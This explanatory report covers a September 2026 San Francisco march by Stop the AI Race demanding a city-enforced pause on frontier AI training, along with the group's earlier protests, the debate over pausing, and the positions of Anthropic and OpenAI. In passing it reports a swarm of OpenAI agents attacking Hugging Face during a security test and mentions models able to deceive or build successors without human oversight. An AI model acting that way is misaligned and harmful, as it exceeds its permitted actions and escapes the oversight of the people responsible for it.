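# The September 2026 San Francisco March for a Pause in the AI Race

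## What happened on 17 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 17 September 2026, the group Stop the AI Race held a small protest march in San Francisco against the training of ever more powerful artificial intelligence. The announced route ran from the headquarters of OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and ended at City Hall. The marchers wanted Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city until stronger safeguards exist. The march took place on the last day of Dreamforce, the yearly conference of the business software company Salesforce.

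OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both have their headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive is Sam Altman. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude, and its chief executive is Dario Amodei.

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best yet built. Companies train these models by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The AI race is the competition among these companies, and between the United States and China, to build more capable models first. A pause is a halt to training more powerful models. People could keep using existing ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safeguards are the tests, technical protections and rules meant to keep a model from causing serious harm. One example is a test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological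 weapon.

### The route and the timetable

Michaël Trazzi, the group's founder, posted the plan on an online forum on 15 September. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, described a "rapid-response" march with this timetable:

- 9:00am: rally at OpenAI, in the Mission Bay district
- 10:00am: march to Anthropic
- 10:45am: rally at Anthropic
- 11:00am: march to City Hall
- 11:30am: rally at City Hall, to finish by noon

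Trazzi planned an hour at OpenAI and 15 minutes at Anthropic, but a march through city traffic can easily run late.

Unlike the group's previous march, on 11 July, the September march ended at City Hall, because the group had a demand for the city. The July march addressed the AI companies. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture report for the news site Mission Local, shows the July marchers going from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In September, Trazzi also asked employees of the AI companies to join in putting the demand to the mayor and the supervisors.

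Anthropic's office was the stop closest to Dreamforce. Trazzi had given its address as 500 Howard Street when he announced the group's March demonstration, and the novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, placed it beside the Transbay Transit Center in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). The conference was further along the same street, in and around the Moscone Center. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors had authorised closing the sidewalks on both sides of Howard Street between 3rd and 4th Streets from 12 to 18 September (*Temporary Sidewalk Closure*, 2026). The office is about two long blocks east of that stretch, roughly half a kilometre away.

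City Hall lies to the west, on the far side of the conference. Trazzi's post doesn't list the streets between the stops, but the obvious route to City Hall is along Market Street, two blocks north of the closed part of Howard Street. A march that took it would have passed within a few minutes' walk of the conference halls without crossing the conference grounds. The opening rally in Mission Bay was well over a kilometre south of the conference.

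The local television station KTVU placed the protest closer than that, in a story headlined *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). But the story already had that headline at 6:22am, more than two and a half hours before the first rally was due to begin, so it is weak evidence of where anyone stood.

### How many people came

KTVU's early version of the story had no crowd figure. By 2:52pm Torrez had added that "about two dozen protesters" had gathered that morning. This estimate does not show whether people joined or left between OpenAI and City Hall.

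Even so, far fewer people came than to the group's earlier marches. Trazzi had expected about 140 people on 21 March and about 200 on 11 July, and Hunter reported that "hundreds" came in July. The organiser's forecasts and the reporter's estimate may be wrong, but no plausible error in either would explain so large a gap.

Timing is probably part of the reason. Both earlier marches ran from noon to four on a Saturday. The September march began at nine on a Thursday, when many supporters would have had to miss work to attend, although the hour suited an appeal to AI company employees on their way to the office. The September march also had less organisation behind it. Trazzi's forum post about the March demonstration also appeared only two days ahead, but he could already name several speakers and a coalition of groups, and in July he counted 13 groups. His September post lists no speakers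 and gives no expected attendance.

The protesters' demand concerned the training of new frontier models and would not have affected the AI products on show at Dreamforce. It was narrower than the "disapproval of artificial intelligence" that KTVU's summary attributed to them. Sloan, who supports the group, wrote that the precision of the demand had won him over, and that he would not have joined the July march if its message had been simply that AI is bad. The July demand was for a conditional pause, in which each company would publicly promise to stop if every other major developer credibly did the same.

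### Why the march came at short notice

The plan was public by the morning of Tuesday 15 September, when the local news site SFist listed it among the day's stories. That left two days. The events that led up to it had come quickly:

- **10 September:** Mayor Lurie called the city's rising rents an "emergency". Mission Local (2026) attributed the rise to the AI boom and put it at 26 percent in a year for the median rent.
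- **By 12 September:** Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the development of advanced AI.
- **By 14 September:** President Trump played down the need to check AI development and said he did not want to give up the American lead over China. An Anthropic researcher had by then resigned with a public warning about the dangers of the technology, and Anthropic had said that it had blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons.
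- **14 September:** SFist reported that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, as it had planned to do.
- **15 September:** Dreamforce opened, and Trazzi posted his call to march.

Barmann's *Tuesday Morning Topline* (2026) and ABC7 San Francisco's *Dreamforce welcomes more than 43,000 to SF* (2026) are the sources for the sequence of events that began with Amodei's appeal and ended with Trump's reply.

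Trazzi wrote that over the previous week both Amodei and Altman had argued for government intervention in "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety research can keep up. The federal government had not answered them, he wrote, so the group would ask the local authorities to step in. Trump's remarks did answer them in a way, but not as the marchers wanted, and they made quick action from Washington look less likely. That helps to explain why the group, which had until then addressed its demands to chief executives, turned to a city government within days.

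In his post, Trazzi uses the executives' term "pacing" more broadly than they do. He asks the city to enforce "a pause" in one sentence and "a full pacing" of frontier development in another, as if the two were the same, although pacing can mean slowing training down and a pause means stopping it.

The post does not mention Dreamforce. Barmann pointed out that the march fell on the last day of the conference. The overlap offered obvious advantages to a small group seeking attention, but Trazzi said he acted that week because the executives had changed their tone.

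### The conference and the reactions

Dreamforce has taken place in San Francisco since 2003. More than 43,000 people attended in 2026, about 1,800 times KTVU's estimate of the number of protesters. The conference had close ties to both companies on the route. Salesforce and Anthropic had announced a joint offering, Claudeforce, on 26 August, according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2026 Media Resources* (2026). Amodei appeared on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and the conference's organisers had also promised a conversation between Benioff and Altman.

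AI safety, the marchers' subject, had already dominated Dreamforce's opening day, and industry leaders were openly divided over it, according to Kelly (2026) in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*. The leaders spoke two days before the march, so their remarks show where they stood that week but were not replies to the protesters.

Amodei told Benioff that the pace of progress in both the technology and the economics of AI had shocked him most. He wanted Anthropic to examine its record, recommit to transparency and spend more on safety, and then bring the rest of the industry together to set standards. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, said that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety. He also told an audience of about 12,000 that AI needed no new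 laws. When a reporter asked Benioff about regulation, he called the moment "very fluid" and said that regulations around the models already existed. In these accounts, which come from ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026), no speaker proposes to stop training new models.

Huang's rule also doesn't cover the pause the marchers were asking about. The rule applies when a company releases a finished model to customers, while a pause applies before the company starts training it.

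Benioff also made a local argument. He compared the coming share offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic to another gold rush for San Francisco and said the companies would bring more than $10 billion into the local economy. OpenAI's postponement had by then delayed part of that money, but the city's leaders might still fear losing it if they ordered the two companies to stop their main work.

Conference visitors had differing views on AI. As they arrived the weekend before, ABC7 San Francisco interviewed several people about the calls for a slowdown. Scott Stafford, at his eighth Dreamforce, said that he loved the technology and used AI "all over the place". Tecla Solari, who works in the AI industry and had come from Switzerland, saw dangers and many opportunities. Yashas Hariprasad, a computer science professor, thought that developers did need to slow down. Ken Goldberg, who teaches robotics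 at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke of a paradigm shift and of dramatic improvements in the previous couple of weeks. These interviews are too few to represent 43,000 people, but they show that there was some sympathy for a slowdown around the conference before the march.

On the evening of the march, Kafton (2026) reported for KTVU, in *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on*, that AI was the main concern of the conference's attendees, speakers and hosts. The mayor's office issued no press release about the protest. The San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *News from the Office of the Mayor* (2026) lists a statement on public transport funding on 16 September and nothing more until 21 September, when Lurie welcomed a state law against dangerous street stunts by drivers.

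## The marchers: who they are, what they asked for and why

Michaël Trazzi, the founder of Stop the AI Race, is a former AI safety researcher from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. He was 29 when he described his work and his fears to Business Insider in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025). He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, before moving into media with a YouTube channel, a podcast on AI safety and short films. He also directed a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

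The group held its first march in March 2026, but it traces its campaign to a protest six months earlier, when Trazzi and two other men went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street and began a hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the lobby's security guard and said he would continue the strike until Amodei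 met him. Two weeks later the company had not publicly responded.

Within days Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. In his opening statement, which a forum user reproduced in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), Trazzi declared support for Reichstadter but asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Reichstadter had wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi's group made his conditional demand the basis of its marches in March and July 2026.

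Trazzi ended his fast after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. The others continued, and Trazzi says in *Documentary Screening At Mox* that the whole protest lasted more than 30 days.

Some people who shared the strikers' fears thought the method was a mistake. One critic wrote on an online forum that AI companies were unlikely to give in to a hunger strike by a few outsiders, and that the strikers were acting on their feelings without a worked-out plan. Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter's protest. He thought his own request was modest and that Hassabis could grant it without contradicting his earlier statements about safety. Trazzi also defended the choice of Anthropic as a target, although he considered it more careful than its competitors. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the door would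 start arguments inside the company, and that Amodei had spoken openly about the risks and would look inconsistent if he ignored the protest.

In January 2026 the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis at Davos, the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Switzerland, whether he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi and his group have described his reply in several ways. Trazzi wrote in a forum comment that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause on that condition. On its event page for March, the group wrote more cautiously that Hassabis would be open to it but that international coordination was a key bottleneck. Trazzi later called the reply "a statement (or at least a comment / answer)". The cautious versions are probably more accurate, since the group marched to DeepMind's San Francisco office in July to ask Hassabis again for a commitment.

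### The marches of 21 March and 11 July 2026

The demonstration in March began at Anthropic. From there the marchers were to walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay, then west to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and finish with food in Dolores Park. Trazzi said the protest was a response to Anthropic's decision in February to remove a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable.

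The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that has warned about advanced AI for many years; David Krueger of the advocacy group Evitable; and Will Fithian, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The coalition included the campaign groups PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First. Trazzi forecast about 140 people and expected the march to be the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of people outside Anthropic, but that count is imprecise and covers only the opening rally.

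The group planned its second march for 27 June, then moved it to 11 July. On the way from OpenAI to Anthropic, the marchers crossed the Fourth Street Bridge and passed the baseball stadium during a Giants game. They had a marching band and a large blue banner with the words "AI is not inevitable". Some time before the march, Trazzi counted six organisations in the coalition, among them the National Union of Healthcare Workers, and hoped that the League of Women Voters would join. By 7 July he counted 13, and his forecast of the crowd had risen from about 110 to about 200.

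Sloan put the July crowd in the "low hundreds", which fits both Trazzi's last forecast and the "hundreds" that Hunter reported. The July crowd was probably larger than March's, but none of the three gives a head count, so the difference is unknown.

### How the demand changed

The group began its campaign with a request to one executive. A year later, it was asking a city government to use its powers, and an allied group in Paris was calling for an international treaty.

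| Protest | Who must act | On what condition | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, London | Hassabis, by a public statement | All other major AI companies agree to halt too | DeepMind's development of frontier models |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Amodei, Altman and Musk, by public commitments | Every other major lab in the world credibly does the same | Development of new frontier models |
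| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, by public commitments | Every other major AI company, and China, does the same | Development of more powerful models |
| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | The mayor and the Board of Supervisors, by declaring an emergency and enforcing a pause | None concerning other companies or countries | Frontier development in San Francisco |
| 14 November 2026, Paris | Governments, by an international treaty | Agreement between states | The AI race |

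For its demonstration in March, Stop The AI Race (2026) worded its demand as "every major AI lab CEO publicly commits to a conditional global pause". The group called this a "pause in principle" and added that independent auditors should check that everyone complied. Trazzi's July announcement does not mention auditors, but it adds China to the parties that would have to stop. Before the March protest, SFist (2026) had already written that a pause by every other lab would have to include the Chinese labs, which it said seemed impossible.

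The phrase "does the same" has two possible meanings. A company might promise to stop once its rivals have stopped, in which case every company could wait for another to go first. Or it might promise to stop once every rival has made the same promise, in which case the pause would start for all of them when the last company signed. A commenter on *You should come to The AI Protest* (2026), a supporter's appeal on the forum LessWrong, preferred the second reading and called it a "self-ratifying" commitment, but the group's slogans don't specify either one.

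The September demand had no such condition. Although the group had told executives for a year that they would never have to stop alone, the order it now wanted from the city would have stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier development in San Francisco while their rivals elsewhere carried on. In March, Trazzi had told ABC7 San Francisco that enforcement could follow "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause", but in September he asked for enforcement first.

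By then many people in the industry were calling for a slowdown, and asking the executives for another statement would have achieved less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model so capable that the company's leaders spoke of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go.

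The call for an emergency declaration also had a precedent among the hunger strikers. In April 2022 Reichstadter had fasted for 14 days to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, to declare a climate emergency. Both he and Trazzi described AI as an emergency in their September 2025 statements. Trazzi does not mention the Florida protest in his call to the 2026 march, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

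A different organisation, PauseAI's French branch Pause IA, called the November march. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that it would lead marchers from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand a treaty. The embassies were those of the two countries whose agreement matters most. A treaty would also restore the condition missing from the September demand, that each side would stop only if the other did.

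### The argument for a pause

The marchers' case starts with AI that can do AI research. Trazzi told Business Insider that the models of 2025 were approaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he took to mean AI that can perform any economically valuable task a human can. The real danger, he said, was that a system able to automate research and development could build a more powerful successor, which could build another, without human oversight. He gave ABC7 San Francisco the same reason in March and said that the heads of the companies themselves acknowledged the risk of human extinction.

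Trazzi did not think this point had arrived yet. In a forum comment, he used an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every five months. He calculated that, at that rate, AI would by January 2028 succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month, and by April 2029 it would succeed 80% of the time. How close the danger is remains disputed, but his argument rests only on the claim that a pause should come before it.

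The next step in the argument is that safeguards will not be ready in time. Trazzi has sorted people who worry about AI into groups. Some think it is nearly impossible to stop the race, so they work on making superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as safe as they can. Others think it is nearly impossible to make it safe while companies are racing, so they work on stopping the race. People who are unsure about both want money and effort to go to each. He also described a worry that safety research may give companies cover, since they can point to it while they build more powerful models.

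This explains how people who agree about the danger can choose either to work for an AI company or to protest outside it. By September 2026, some people inside the companies also believed that safeguards were falling behind. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

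The marchers say the companies don't slow down because each is racing the others. The group's March event page quotes Amodei as wishing for "5 to 10 years" and as losing sleep over the "incredible market race". He also argued that he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. The group accepted that slowing down takes coordination, so it wanted every executive to say publicly that he would stop along with the others. None of them could then use the others as his reason for continuing.

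Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that the coordination is as hard as people suppose. She points out that four of the people caught in the race are Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who are rich, powerful and well connected and say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether they really could not work out the details of checking on one another, or get the leader of China to talk to them. Her questions put the burden on the executives to explain what they have tried, but don't show that the checking, which is the harder part of the problem, would work.

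The marchers also distinguish between expecting to pause and committing to it. In a passage that Sloan quotes, the Anthropic Institute, a research body within the company, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems for verifying a slowdown existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down too. Sloan thought these conditions reflected the spirit of the marchers' demand. Trazzi was less satisfied. A company that "expects" to pause has only made a forecast, so it breaks no promise if it doesn't pause.

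He has a point about the wording, but the group's complaint against Anthropic weakens it. Anthropic once had a commitment to pause and removed it from its policy. A chief executive's public promise would make a later retreat more embarrassing but could not prevent one. That may be why the group wanted auditors in March and turned to a public authority in September.

The last premise is that the companies will not make such a promise without pressure from outside. Trazzi set out how he thinks protest helps in a comment on another of Grace's posts, *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026):

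- Marches bring in organisations that already campaign on other issues and are starting to worry about AI.
- Press coverage makes AI more important to voters and politicians. Trazzi listed The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Atlantic among the papers that had covered the March protest.
- Pressure leads companies to say more about the conditions under which they would pause. Trazzi noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had published statements on slowing down after the March protest.
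- Repeated questions make a pause a subject that executives cannot avoid. His example was Chang's question to Hassabis, months after the hunger strike.

The order of events fits Trazzi's account, but a company can publish a statement after a protest for unrelated reasons. Trazzi said the group had reasons to believe its protest was instrumental in OpenAI's case but had to keep them private for now, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the claim.

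A person can support the marchers' demand without accepting all these premises. Sloan based his case not on extinction but on facts that he thought even the keenest supporters of fast development accept: AI is powerful, nobody really understands how it works, and its effects on the economy and human psychology are profound and very hard to plan for. He concluded that society should take years over decisions that companies now make in weeks. He also thought a pause would prove that people can still make choices about a technology instead of leaving them to the market. His argument will appeal to many people who find talk of extinction far-fetched. But it supports caution in general, and someone who accepts all his facts could prefer strict rules on the use of AI to a halt in training.

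### Pause now or later

Many people who favour a pause in principle would rather wait. Grace listed their reasons in *AI pause: the case for ASAP*. Pausing at the last safe moment would give researchers the most advanced AI possible to help with safety work. Society may have only enough of what she called "pausing credit" for a pause of a few months, and should not waste it. If a pause came and no disaster seemed near, the public might turn against AI safety altogether. And today's models may not be dangerous yet.

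She doubted all four. Nobody can stop an industry at a precise moment, she argued, so development would continue into the danger while governments were still trying to halt it. A pause now would make another one easier, because the institutions for it would exist and people would have seen that it can happen. The public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and a successful pause would encourage them. Nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and by the time everyone is sure, it will be late to begin.

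*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) added that AI able to do most jobs at least as well as skilled people would be worth so much that companies would lobby intensely against a pause. Such AI would also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably more than it would speed up safety work, because progress in capability is easier to measure. A government would struggle to catch people who broke the pause if one person in a garage with a good model could do what once took a team of specialists. Dickens acknowledged that public anger may make a later pause easier to win if AI begins to take people's jobs.

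Grace's readers debated her claim that practice makes a second pause easier. One argued that after the Covid-19 lockdowns, political opposition to such measures had time to organise, so a country that has acted once may be less willing to act again. Another answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research. A third thought an early pause had about an even chance of making a later one more likely. He argued that if the United States paused alone while the risk was still low, China could catch up and the idea of a pause could lose credibility.

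Readers also disagreed about how long a pause takes to arrange. One thought Washington could very quickly tell the big American companies to stop, then work out the details. Another expected years of public campaigning, technical proposals and failed negotiations before any agreement took effect. Grace's advice to start early is much more persuasive if the second reader is right.

In the discussion thread, one reader asked what a pause would forbid: training runs above a set amount of computation, new data centres, or models that score higher on tests. Another asked what would have to happen before the pause ended. Trazzi's contribution to the thread deals with how protest could bring a pause about and answers neither question. SFist had written in March that the organisers had not been explicit about what they wanted to accomplish during a pause. In his call to the September march, Trazzi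 asked the city for a pause, again without saying what would have to happen before the city lifted it.

### Disagreements within the movement

Stop the AI Race is easy to confuse with two older groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. All three protest against the same companies, but they disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

PauseAI is the largest of the three organisations. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to the Longterm Wiki, it now has national chapters on several continents, and Maxime Fournes is its chief executive. It wants an international pause on training frontier models until developers can prove the models are safe. Its members both protest and lobby politicians, and at its 2026 conference they made signs, trained to meet their representatives and then met them. One participant wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon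 2026* that the group's nonviolence and its work for a treaty were more reasonable than expected. PauseAI marched with Trazzi's coalition in March, and in July protesters held up a giant "PAUSE AI" banner under OpenAI's headquarters.

Stop AI, to which Reichstadter belonged at the time of his hunger strike, wants a permanent ban. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed* (2025), he explained that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, while PauseAI would allow it once somebody can build it safely. In a press release of July 2025, Stop AI argued that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever. If that is true, no amount of safety research could justify ending a pause. PauseAI's position assumes that the research can succeed. Stop the AI Race's March and July demands did not require supporters to settle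 this question, which helped the group gather people from both camps.

The groups also differ in how confrontational they are willing to be. Members of Stop AI have chained themselves to OpenAI's premises, and Trazzi thought this would have made it harder to stay outside OpenAI for a hunger strike. His own marches were peaceful, and the July march was to have a police escort throughout.

Another disagreement concerns the models people already use. SFist described Stop AI's mission as ending the industry, "full stop", which would presumably mean withdrawing ChatGPT and Claude as well. Sloan stressed that the July march was not a call to ban language models. He cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's observation that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing what already exists. Some supporters of a pause worry about a ban that covers only the release of new models and lets companies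 keep training them in private. A reader of Grace's post called that "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it would remove outside scrutiny of the companies' internal systems and barely reduce their incentive to build more.

Many of the marchers came for other reasons. In his July announcement, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimated that about half of the participants came from the AI safety community and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought a protest of this kind had to work that way. *You should come to The AI Protest* warned readers to expect people who cared about data centres' water use, about chatbots and child suicide, or about never using AI. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic in 2025, mentioned lost jobs, data privacy and the environmental damage from data centres. Housing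 adds to the resentment in San Francisco. SFist compared the March protest to the demonstrations of the early 2010s, when residents blamed technology workers and their commuter buses for rising rents.

A pause on frontier development would do little about most of these complaints, at least at first. Existing models could still replace workers, and companies would still need data centres to run them. The organisers had good reasons to welcome these allies anyway, since the AI safety community is small. But a crowd with a dozen different grievances made the march's message less clear to onlookers, and Sloan had come because the demand was precise.

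The mixed crowd was also a problem for the AI company employees Trazzi most wanted to attract. The LessWrong appeal told them to expect chants of "Quit Your Job" and urged them to come anyway. Unlike nurses and artists, they could tell the public that they understood these systems from the inside and still wanted them slowed down. For those who feared for their careers, the appeal noted that California law gives employees some protection for political activity. It also advised them to bring colleagues, because each person would draw less attention in a group of ten.

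## The companies: slow down together, with government setting the pace

By the time the marchers gathered outside OpenAI on 17 September, Amodei and Altman, the heads of the two companies on the route, had both said publicly that AI development needed to slow down, though neither had agreed to stop. They wanted the leading companies to slow down together, under rules that governments would make or at least back. In the meantime, each offered to let outside inspectors into his own company.

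### Amodei's plan of 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. He proposed a plan in three steps:

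- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives a team of outside experts lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
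- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of the other frontier companies. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, pointed out that the commitment did not pause Anthropic's development of new models or slow its training runs. Evaluators would matter more once several companies had agreed on a limit, because each would want to know that the others were keeping to it.

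The parts of the plan that would slow training all required rival companies to accept the limits, and Amodei thought some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to build better models more slowly, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if their reasons were good.

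Amodei also ruled out what the marchers wanted. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By pacing he meant that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. The New York Times described the essay as a call for a global slowdown, in a report that Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes at length. That is a fair description of his aim, but a reader of the headline could easily have thought he supported the march.

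The marchers had not explained what should happen during a pause, but Amodei was more specific. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Slowing down to study their alignment would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He argued that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

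He expected that in a coordinated slowdown the companies would lose no commercial advantage and the United States would keep all of its lead over China. The companies' relative positions are easier to preserve than the national lead, because American companies can all slow down by the same amount. If only they slow down, the lead shrinks, and a slowdown of a year or two could erase much of it.

### What Altman said

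Altman had begun to talk about pacing in July. He called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Axios reported him saying that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities. The July pause is the clearest case of either company stopping training because of a danger, though OpenAI did so in response to a breach of its own and not under any agreement with its rivals.

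Altman complained that government had done too little. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (3 September 2026), he recalled that after he first testified before Congress in 2023, he had expected it to pass a basic framework for advanced AI. He said it had not done so because the technology moved quickly and legislators struggled to know what to regulate without holding back innovation. He also criticised "doomerism" in the service of power or a worldview, and optimism that ignores the risks.

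Six days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the company's official requests. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported on 8 September that Pachocki had described growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down.

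In the same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down in cooperation with other companies and that some rivals might refuse to join, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI considering slowing the development of AI* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI declined to comment, but Altman responded publicly to Amodei's essay within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote on X, adding that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

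On Sunday 13 September Altman acknowledged that turning towards safety would have downsides. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought they were worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. In a blog post, he and Pachocki also called for an international body with the power to slow frontier development if necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in the same post they retreated from OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and instead described people and machines working in "tandem".

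Altman's position that week was therefore close to Amodei's. He wanted national rules, an international body and evaluators inside the companies, and he expected any slowdown to be joint. His reply to Amodei did not specify a limit on training or an event that would make OpenAI stop.

### Earlier promises to stop

Both companies had once made written promises that went further, at least on paper.

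OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was a small non-profit laboratory. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

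Stop The AI Race cited this clause in its call to the summer march as a promise to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to artificial general intelligence. That description leaves out the condition that the other project must also share OpenAI's values and care about safety, and OpenAI would judge whether it does. The clause also does not provide for a pause, because OpenAI and the leading project would still build the system together. It does show that in 2018 OpenAI thought a company could reasonably promise in advance to give up the race, which is much of what the marchers were asking for eight years later.

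At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis's answer about a conditional pause came closer to their demand. Amodei also spoke there and, according to Stop The AI Race, said that he and Hassabis would "figure something out" if they were the only two in the race. He argued that if Washington stopped selling advanced chips to Chinese developers, the race would come down to companies like theirs, which could settle the matter between them.

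Hassabis's condition was that everybody had already agreed, while Amodei's was that the competitors he trusted least had fallen behind. A pause that China joined would satisfy Hassabis, but export controls could meet Amodei's condition without any Chinese promise. Neither man turned his answer into a written commitment, and Altman and Musk, who were also in the race, had no part in the exchange.

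A month later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. When it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This applied whatever other companies were doing. The policy's third version separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from those it recommended to the whole industry. It allowed for a "delay" in development only if Anthropic's leaders judged both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

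Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, the difficulty of measuring whether a model had become dangerous, and safety requirements that would be hard for any company to meet alone.

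Stop The AI Race wrote that Anthropic "quietly" dropped the commitment. That word is unfair, since the company published the new policy and explained it to the press, but the complaint itself is sound. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is valuable precisely when rivals are pressing ahead, and Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because rivals were doing so.

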